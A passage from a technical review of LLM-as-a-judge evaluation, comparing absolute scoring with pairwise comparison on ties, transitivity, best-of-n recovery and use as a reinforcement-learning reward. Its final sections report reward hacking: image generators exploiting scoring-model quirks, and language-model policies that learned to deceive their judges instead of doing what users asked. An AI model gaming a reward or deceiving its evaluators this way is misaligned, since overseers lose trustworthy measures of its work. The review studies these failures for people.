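Expected scores can lose information too. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 2 and 4 both produce an expected score of 3. Finer scores can also create conflicts, because any difference between two scores contradicts a tied comparison. Wang and colleagues recommend treating two scores as equal if they fall within a small tolerance of each other.

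The finer scores also produced better training data. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO training on preferred and rejected answers chosen with these scores, compared with 20.9% when the scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5. Correcting for answer length reduced the difference from 3.2 points to 1.4.

### Breaking ties with probabilities

For comparisons, TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of each verdict over both orders. Suppose the judge favors whichever answer comes first.

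| Order | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The judge's printed verdict is A in one order and B in the other, which the ordinary method records as a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders and picks A because the judge's preference for A was slightly stronger. An alternative version keeps the verdict from the order in which the text is more predictable to the judge model. This also reduced contradictions, but by less than adding probabilities did for three of the four judges tested.

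Much of TrustJudge's reduction in inconsistency may come from having fewer ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) cites TrustJudge's finding that ties cause 85% to 90% of the violations. In one such violation, A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. If a coin toss settled each tie, only one of the four possible outcomes would form a cycle, so three quarters of these violations would disappear. Coin tosses would also turn a quarter of three-way ties, which count as consistent, into cycles. TrustJudge reduced the share of inconsistent sets by 73% to 81%, but Wang and colleagues don't compare it with coin tosses.

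The same problem affects the paper's evidence on accuracy. TrustJudge raised the share of comparisons that matched the reference by 1.2 to 6.9 points, but a tie counts as wrong when the reference has a winner. If the old method tied on 14% of such pairs, picking a winner at random for each tie would have raised its accuracy on them by about 7 points.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

Contradictions matter for leaderboards that compare every model with the same opponent. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by their win rates against a baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 models 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list. On average, 61% kept the same rank between any two lists.

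These changes don't prove that the judge contradicted itself. Suppose it ranks three models' answers to three prompts as follows.

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent, yet A beats B on two prompts out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This is Condorcet's paradox, from voting theory. With A as the baseline, C looks better than B, but with C as the baseline, B looks better than A. Models with different strengths can therefore change rank when the baseline changes, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

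Xu and colleagues also looked for contradictions on individual prompts. They counted the judge's preference as a tie if its probability, averaged over both answer orders, was between 0.475 and 0.525. With this rule, GPT-4-Turbo's choices violated transitivity on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9% to 22.9%, depending on which three models they compared. They conclude that the weaker judge is less transitive. Without the tie rule, however, the rates were similar, at 0.3% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.3% to 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The difference between the judges came from ties, which GPT-3.5-Turbo produced often because its verdict depended heavily on answer order.

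When GPT-4-Turbo compared three models of similar strength, asking for reasons before the verdict made its choices less sensitive to answer order but also less transitive. The number of prompts on which all its choices survived an order swap rose from 217 to 301, while the number with a transitivity violation rose from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie rule.

Their remedy is to compare every model with every other in a round-robin tournament, then fit a Bradley–Terry model that treats the judge's probabilities as fractional wins. Because the fit combines results against all opponents, no single baseline determines the ranking. They measured success by agreement with the human votes on Chatbot Arena.

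| Ranking method | Kendall correlation | Kendall correlation, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.632 | 0.821 |
| Round-robin with Bradley–Terry | 0.684 | 0.863 |

Twenty models form 190 pairs, so these correlations imply that the fixed baseline put 35 pairs in the wrong order and the round-robin 30. With the length correction, the figures fall to 17 and 13. The round-robin helped, but correcting for answer length helped much more. A full round-robin also needs 190 matches between models, while a fixed baseline needs 19. Xu and colleagues got nearly the same agreement with fewer matches by pairing each new model with about log₂(M) opponents of similar strength, where M is the number of models.

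Average cycle rates can hide inconsistency on particular prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles. Depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one cycle. For one article, 30.4% of Mistral Small's triples were cyclic, more than the 25% expected from picking winners at random.

### Newer judges and trained judges

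Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested more recent judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different strength wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all of them in the hard set. The table shows how often a verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

| Judge | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
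|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Human raters | 14.5 | 33.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 76.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, trained from Mistral | – | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 81.5 |
| M-Prometheus-7B, trained from Qwen | – | 52.8 |

Training as a judge clearly helped, but Prometheus-2-7B still changed its verdict on more than half of the hard pairs, despite the high transitivity its developers had measured. The human figure isn't quite comparable because different people judged the two orders, so it also includes disagreement between raters.

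Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on six answers (15 pairs, each in both orders) would have to change to fit one ranking. GPT-5-Chat's verdicts needed an average of 6.7 changes on the hard set. About 6.5 of these came from pairs where the verdict flipped when the order was reversed, because no ranking can match both verdicts on such a pair. Cycles added very little, though the flipped pairs may hide some cycles.

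GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones. Tied scores could explain much of the drop, since six answers from one model often deserve the same score. Having the judge first write a rubric for the question and use it for every pair reduced the flip rate by 16.1%.

### Asking the same question again

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeat each comparison 50 times. Only the order of the answers and the randomness of the output changed between runs. The flip rate, defined here as the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common one, averaged 13.6%.

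Flip rates varied widely across tasks. The median task had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight tasks per judge exceeded 20%. The flip rate also understates how often a second run gives a different result. If a judge picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely output, reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in OpenAI's service. If the order of the answers still varied between runs, position bias could also be a cause.

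A majority vote over several runs is more stable than a single run. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs with 86.6% probability, and the judges needed 11 runs on average to reach 95%. For the less stable tasks, even 50 runs were not enough, because voting helps less when the judge's preference is weaker. If a judge picks A in 80% of runs, A wins a vote over 11 independent runs 99% of the time. If it picks A in 60%, A wins only 75% of the time.

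Scores also varied when a judge scored the same answer repeatedly. The standard deviation was about 0.6 points on the 10-point scale, well above the average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 between the two answers' mean scores. A single pair of scores is therefore weak evidence of which answer is better.

Yagubyan also bases the claim that comparison exaggerates weak preferences on these small gaps. But the statistical test for that claim pooled all 29 tasks, so tasks where A scored higher could cancel out tasks where B did. An average of 50 scores is also far more precise than one score. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error on a single task's gap is about 0.24 points, so some of the gaps were probably real, and the comparisons may have detected them.

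### Consistent and wrong

If the answers have a true ranking, a cycle proves that the judge has made a mistake, but a judge can also be wrong without contradicting itself. J1's consistency reward avoids this problem by requiring the verdict to be correct in both orders, not merely the same.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two judges scored each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet Qwen's scores were closer to human ratings. On mathematics, LLaMA's scores had a correlation of 0.03 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's.

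Repeated votes have the same limitation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement among a model's own samples only weakly predicts correctness. The most consistent frontier model agreed strongly with itself on 77% of results from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but 48% of those answers were wrong. The study tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers, but a majority vote can't correct a judge's repeated errors either.

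Consistency can still be a useful sign of quality across judges. Feng and colleagues found that judges with more order flips made more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 13 models. In Qian, Sun and colleagues' *Who can we trust?* (2026), judges with fewer cycles tended to agree better with people. But stronger models are usually more consistent and more accurate, so neither result shows that making a given judge more consistent would make it more accurate.

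Brocai and Becker found a weaker link between consistency and ranking quality when they had six small judges rank school texts by readability and student essays by quality. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after an order swap on only 22% of the readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Most flips involved texts of similar quality, and judging both orders turned them into ties, which did little harm to a ranking of 200 texts. Consistency predicted ranking quality well only on pairs that people had rated far apart. These results are less reassuring for a developer choosing between several good answers from one model, because most of those answers are close in quality.

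Cycle rates can't show which format is more reliable, because a judge that scores each answer once can't produce a cycle. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's, even if the judge assigned the scores at random. Cycles become possible if the judge scores both answers afresh for every comparison, since A could get an 8 against B and a 6 against C.

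## A GPT-5 judge choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection can test both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison, unlike cycle rates. The judge has to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, so its mistakes cause a measurable loss of quality.

Eddie Landesberg studied this task in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026). The main test uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. Llama-3.3-70B wrote three of the answers, one of them under different instructions, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. A judge that Landesberg identifies as GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 without written feedback. Each answer has a reference score, which Landesberg treats as its true quality.

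### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. In this invented example, the two correlations differ even more.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many kilometres is 5 miles? | A | 85 | 90 |
| How many kilometres is 5 miles? | B | 90 | 85 |
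| How many kilometres is 5 miles? | C | 95 | 90 |
| Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow? (no internet access) | A | 35 | 50 |
| Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow? (no internet access) | B | 40 | 45 |
| Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow? (no internet access) | C | 45 | 50 |

The correlation is 0.98 over all six answers, because the judge scores every answer to the easy question far above every answer to the impossible one, but it is zero within each prompt. The judge gives the same top score to A and C, one of which is the best answer and the other the worst, so the user has to choose between them at random.

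In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore splits into two parts:

0.53 × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47

The 0.53 is the correlation between the prompts' average scores, calculated from the other figures. The first part comes from identifying which prompts get good answers, and only the second part helps the judge choose among answers to the same prompt. A judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random could still reach a correlation of 0.41.

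### Recovery

Landesberg measures the value of a judge's choices by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

Each term is an average reference score. If random picks average 70, the best answers 80 and the judge's picks 72, recovery is 20%.

In the main test, recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, while random choice would do so for 25%.

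One reason was that the judge often gave tied scores. It used only about 20 different scores, and the two answers tied in about 67% of pairs. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score.

Poor ranking also lowered recovery. If scores were normally distributed and never tied, an answer scoring z standard deviations above average would on average be only ρz standard deviations above average in quality, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation between score and quality. Recovery would then equal ρ, which is 27% here. Actual recovery is only 6 points lower, but this gap understates the effect of ties because coarse scores also reduce ρ.

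Landesberg also had five other models score answers to about 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8 | 43.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7 | 18.6 |

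Claude Sonnet 4 tied slightly more often than Gemini-2.5-flash but recovered twice as much, so the number of ties alone doesn't determine how useful the scores are.

Recovery also depends on which answers the judge chooses between. The dataset includes a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Adding it raised the main judge's recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% and its overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts where all four answers came from one model, which is how developers usually apply best-of-n selection, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 2.2%.

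### Scoring and comparing the same pairs

The largest test of the two formats used 7,000 pairs of answers. According to Landesberg, the GPT-5 judge that had scored the answers also compared them. The prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

| Format | Ties (%) | Accuracy without ties (%) | Accuracy with half credit (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 59.8 | 75.2 | 60.5 | 21.1 |
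| Comparison | 3.9 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 61.2 |

In both rows, recovery is twice the half-credit accuracy minus 100, apart from rounding. This suggests that Landesberg counted every pair equally here, however far apart the answers were in quality.

Pairwise comparison leads absolute scoring by 20 points even when ties get half credit. In J1, the two formats scored about the same when ties were counted that way. 500 of the pairs include a deliberately bad answer and are easy in either format, but leaving them out would hardly narrow the gap.

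Fewer ties are an advantage only if the extra verdicts are right, and in Landesberg's test most of them were. The comparing judge picked a winner in 97.9% of the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference scores differed, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

### Choosing among four answers

Pairwise comparison did worse when Landesberg ran a full best-of-4 test. Comparing every pair takes six calls, while scoring each answer separately takes four. Each comparison also includes two answers, so the method uses more tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for.

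| Judge | Method | Calls per prompt | Total tokens | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Scoring | 4 | 199,087 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Comparing all pairs | 6 | 478,549 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Comparing four pairs | 4 | – | 14.5 |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Scoring | 4 | 180,389 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Comparing all pairs | 6 | 370,950 | 68.6 |
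| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Comparing four pairs | 4 | – | 73.2 |

Scoring gave better results for both judges with about half as many tokens. The four-pair version matches scoring only in the number of calls, though the paper describes it as matched in tokens. At the average number of tokens per comparison, GPT-4.1-mini's four comparisons per prompt would use about 319,000 tokens in total, 60% more than scoring.

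These samples are small, and four comparisons unexpectedly did better than six, so the exact differences mean little. The judge also saw each pair in only one order, so position bias may have affected the comparisons.

In another best-of-4 analysis on 3,741 prompts, pairwise comparison had 51.3% recovery, against 20.7% for absolute scoring. The analysis reused the existing comparisons and ranked answers by their wins. But only 0.02% of prompts had comparisons for all six pairs, so Landesberg treats this result as exploratory.

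### Which model gave the main scores?

Recovery with GPT-5's scores was 79.8% on the 40 prompts but 21.0% on the full 5,000. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. An earlier paper suggests that the main scores may not have come from GPT-5.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe what appears to be the same dataset, with 5,000 Arena prompts and the same five model set-ups. They used GPT-5 for the reference scores and GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, as the judge. They ran GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0, but GPT-5 at 1.0 because it did not offer 0. The 2026 paper says its GPT-5 judge ran at temperature 0, which fits GPT-4.1-nano better.

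The published descriptions don't make clear whether GPT-4.1-nano produced the main scores. If it did, the test on 7,000 pairs compares a weak model's scores with a strong model's choices, and most of the 40-point gap in recovery could come from the change of model. The result is therefore poor evidence that comparison itself is better. The two small best-of-4 tests used the same model for both formats, and scoring did better in both.

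The reference scores are a problem in either case. If they came from GPT-5, recovery measures agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people, which would favor GPT-5 and the closely related GPT-5.2.

The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation doesn't depend on these labels. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 maths problems, whose answers can be checked. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The gap was smaller because most of the variation was between correct and incorrect answers to the same problem.

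### Using the whole score distribution

If ties are the main weakness of scoring, expected scores should help. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* with four judges, including Prometheus-2-7B. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9 or compared pairs of answers in both orders, with or without a brief explanation first.

The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench, with half credit for ties. For pairwise comparison, "most likely" counts a flip between the two orders as a tie, and "average" combines the probabilities from both orders, as TrustJudge does.

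| Judge and format | Most likely, explanation first | Most likely, no explanation | Average, explanation first | Average, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, comparison | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | 68.9 | 58.9 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B, scoring | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
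| Mistral-7B, comparison | 56.3 | 53.8 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, scoring | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, comparison | 59.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

The average did better than the most likely verdict in every row. Across all the paper's tests, which also cover MT-Bench and side-by-side scoring, it did better in 92 of 120 cases.

For scoring, the gain from using expected scores comes almost entirely from breaking ties. Without an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied in 35% of pairs. On those pairs, the expected scores picked the better answer 69% of the time, 19 points more than a coin toss would. This accounts for about 6.7 points (0.35 × 19) of the 7.1-point gain.

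A finer scale is no substitute for using expected scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose slightly, from 17% to 20%, presumably because the judge kept giving the same few numbers. With expected scores rounded to the nearest whole number, the same change reduced ties from 16% to 3%.

A scale with very few points can still reduce recovery. For a judge with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg calculated recovery of 57.6% with unrounded scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Many judges that write feedback, including Prometheus 2, score answers on a five-point scale.

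### What an explanation does to the distribution

Expected scores help much less when the judge explains its reasoning before scoring. Suppose a judge is unsure whether an answer deserves a 5 or a 7. If it writes that the answer "omits an important step", a 7 becomes less likely. A different explanation could have led to a 7, but the score probabilities after the explanation no longer reflect that.

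Wang and colleagues measured this by the standard deviation of the score distribution, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, an explanation reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The expected score then adds little because it is close to the most likely score.

The better format for Prometheus-2-7B depends on whether the model writes feedback. With feedback and averaged verdicts, comparison beat scoring, 69.7% to 64.6%. Without feedback, scoring reached 75.2% and comparison fell to about chance. The unfamiliar 9-point scale may have hurt the model's scoring.

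Wang and colleagues recommend that strong judges such as GPT-4o compare answers without writing an explanation, and that small judges score answers without writing one. They tried only one explanation prompt per format and did not average over several explanations, though averaging could restore some of the lost spread. J1's scoring judge, which always reasons first, improved considerably when Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 samples.

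Landesberg also found that reasoning first reduced accuracy from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts, while increasing the output from 6 tokens to 287. In a separate test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to a better answer.

Most of that small gain was available with fewer calls. Landesberg simulated a method that scores every answer once, then rescores the top two if they are within 10 points of each other. It reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt, compared with 20 calls for scoring all four answers five times.

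The probabilities are useful for ranking, but they overstate how often the judge is right. In Landesberg's test on 490 pairs, probabilities above 0.8 for the verdict "A" averaged 0.98, yet A was better in only 61% of those cases. Asking the judge to state a probability as a number worked better. Stated probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, and A was better 76% of the time.

### Scores for advice

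How much comparison helps may depend on what the judge assesses. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to vary their approach when giving personal advice. The judges assessed whether a reply was comforting or challenging, and whether it helped the person face reality and make their own decision.

Two judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, assessed six replies to each of 300 situations. They either scored each reply separately on these two traits or judged how it differed from a reply written by a person. The correlation between the two judges' preferences among the six replies was 0.36 when they used separate scores and 0.71 when they used comparisons. Comparisons also matched the majority of human raters more often, 73% of the time versus 63% to 69% for separate scores.

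The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average of k judgments from the correlation r between two single ones:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Separate scores need about 7.1 judgments per reply to reach 0.8, while comparisons need about 1.6. The real saving may be smaller, because Kumar and colleagues average comparisons over both orders. If the 0.71 already includes both orders, 1.6 comparisons take just over three calls. The formula also assumes that the judgments' errors are independent, so seven calls to the same judge would probably help less than it predicts.

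For overall quality, however, separate scores had a correlation of 0.59 between the judges for replies from one model and 0.78 for replies from different models. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 2.8 judgments in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Averaging may explain part of this reliability, because the quality score combines five ratings. Kumar and colleagues don't report a matching comparison test for quality, so comparison might have done better there too.

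Agreement between judges also matters when a judge selects from many replies, since it may pick replies that it overrates. When Gemma chose the best of 64 replies, the improvement in quality by Qwen's scores was 56% of the improvement by Gemma's. For how closely the reply's approach matched the human one, the figure was only 28%.

Comparison was also better in a study of emotional responses to news. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five judges' comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 points more often than direct scores from 1 to 7. Ties don't explain the lead, because they received half credit. Using five judges doesn't explain most of it, at least where the lead was largest, because GPT-5.4's comparisons alone came within 0.5 to 1.4 points of the five-judge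 scale.

### Scores for research papers

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found that pairwise comparison's advantage over absolute scoring came from where the scores fell on the scale. They had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. The model scored each paper from 1 to 10 and, separately, compared pairs of papers. Huang and Zhou turned the comparisons into ratings with Elo, the chess rating system, which raises a paper's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss.

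The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with the human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for scoring and 0.410 for comparison. But when Huang and Zhou accepted every paper rated 6 or higher, scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that the reviewers had rated below 6, while comparison rejected 66.4%. Scoring rejected so few because GPT-4o-mini had given nearly every paper a score between 6 and 8. The Elo ratings from comparison were not clustered this way, partly because Huang and Zhou rescaled them to cover the whole range from 1 to 10.

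They then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, adjusting each method's threshold so that the method rejected 59.5% of papers, the share that actually scored below 6. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Calls per paper | Agreement, threshold of 6 | Agreement, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
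| Scoring | 3 | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Comparison with Elo | 12.5 | 0.076 | 0.079 |

After the adjustment, scoring was slightly better and took about a quarter as many calls. But neither method was good enough to decide which papers to accept. A single human reviewer's agreement with the average of the others was 0.341.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't help find the best papers. In the smaller sample, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest score, so the scores could not identify a top 20. The same limit applies to best-of-n selection. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores without changing their order, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery barely changed (−0.3 points).

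## Judges as the reward in reinforcement learning

A judge that selects the best of several answers only has to find the winner. In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdicts on all the answers change the policy (the model in training), which then writes new answers for the judge to evaluate. Over hundreds of rounds, the policy can learn to write whatever the judge overrates, even if the answers get worse.

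### How GRPO uses scores and choices

Most experiments with judges as the reward use GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the judge's verdicts determine each answer's reward. The advantage measures how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

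The reward is usually the score itself when the judge scores answers, and usually the answer's win rate against the rest of its group when the judge compares them. The table shows an example with a group of four answers. Its last column leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do.

| Verdicts | Rewards | Advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number scores | 8, 8, 7, 7 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
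| Equal scores | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Strict ranking by comparison | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.5, +0.17, −0.17, −0.5 |
| Close expected scores | 7.53, 7.51, 7.49, 7.47 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.03, +0.01, −0.01, −0.03 |

In the first row, the mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each score is one standard deviation from the mean. The policy learns that the first two answers are better than the last two, but it learns nothing about the order within each half, which a strict ranking would provide.

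If a judge gives four answers the same score, training gets no signal, because every reward equals the mean. A judge that must pick a winner in every pair always gives a signal, because four answers make six pairs, and six wins can't be divided equally among four answers. Even if the judge tossed a coin for every pair, training would reinforce some answers and discourage others. The signal from forced choices is useful if the answers with equal scores really differ in quality; otherwise it is noise.

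Expected scores also break ties, and in the last row they produce the same advantages as the strict ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the advantages would be the same if every gap were 100 times larger, with 2 points in place of 0.02.

### Small gaps and large advantages

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to this division. Scoring models often give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt. The division turns these tiny gaps into full-sized advantages, so a slight bias in the scoring model can steer the whole training run. The images became unnaturally dark with one scoring model, even as their scores kept rising, and oversaturated with another.

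The proposed remedy is to use win rates as the reward. Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with scores and with win rates, then tested how well its images matched their prompts. The result rose from 61.3 before training to 63.6 with the better of the two scoring models and 69.5 with win rates. But this comparison also changed the judge, because the win rates came from UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it chooses, and the scores came from the earlier UnifiedReward. When Wang and colleagues converted a scoring model's own scores into win rates, reward hacking also decreased, which is better evidence that the form of the reward matters.

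Their explanation is incomplete, because win rates also enlarge tiny differences. A strict ranking of four images gives advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45 however close the images are. Win rates do limit the effect of extreme scores. If four images score 10, 7.1, 7.0 and 6.9, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three fall below zero. With win rates, the first gets +1.34 and the second gets +0.45, so an image that exploits a quirk of the scoring model gains less.

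The two formats differ more clearly without the division. Absolute scores preserve the size of each gap between answers, so a group of nearly equal answers hardly changes the policy. Win rates from pairwise comparison still spread from 0 to 1 in such a group.

The size of a gap matters most when an answer is usually fine but occasionally terrible. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example in which one option always earns 0 points, while the other earns 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points the other 10%, for an average of −1.1. A win-rate reward favors the second option because it wins 90% of comparisons. Standard GRPO with scores also chose the second option in all 20 of Yu's runs, and only the version without the division chose the safe one.

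### The cost of comparison

Scoring eight answers takes 8 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls, or 56 if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that, with groups of eight, training with a comparing judge took about six times as long as training with a scoring judge on the same hardware. With a scoring judge that reasons before its verdict, 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, and the judge needed as many processors as the policy.

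### Reward hacking in both formats

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that agrees with its teacher also makes a good reward. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, labeled the data for training smaller Qwen3 judges, which then supplied the rewards for training policies. The reference judge then evaluated the policies on 1,000 new prompts. If a policy's reward rises while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting the smaller judge.

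Most experiments used scoring. The judges gave scores from 0 to 9, and the policies received the expected score as their reward. Some judges learned to output a score directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the reference judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference scores. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference scores as Krippendorff's alpha.

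| Scoring judge | Agreement | Result of training policies with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.859 | High scores from the reference judge |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.893 | High scores from the reference judge |

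Agreement on a fixed test set didn't predict what would happen in training. The third and fourth judges agreed with the reference equally well but had opposite effects on the policies. The 14B judge with criteria had the highest agreement, but the policies learned to exploit it. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the exploitation, and penalizing the policy for moving far from its starting point didn't prevent it.

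The amount of reasoning also mattered. Reward hacking was worse when the 8B judge learned from reasoning that averaged 43 tokens than when it learned from reasoning of about 200 tokens. Neither version did as well as the judge that wrote almost 1,000 tokens.

The high scores in the last two rows are misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently deceived the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. The same answers deceived the reference judge, and changing that judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. The policy had found a weakness shared by both judges, perhaps because one had learned its reasoning from the other. MENLO's judges also rated its policy more highly than people did, but the human raters still found that its answers had improved.

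Pairwise comparison didn't prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues trained two 8B judges to compare answers, one with reasoning and one without, and used the win rate as the reward for a Llama-3.1-8B policy. The judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs, but the policy still learned to exploit it. The policy trained with the reasoning judge, which agreed on 94.8%, scored highly but again relied on deception.

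Win rates also make the problem harder to notice during training. The average win rate within a group is always 0.5, whether the answers are good or bad, so the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues had to track progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

### Why the Arena-Hard results don't settle the question

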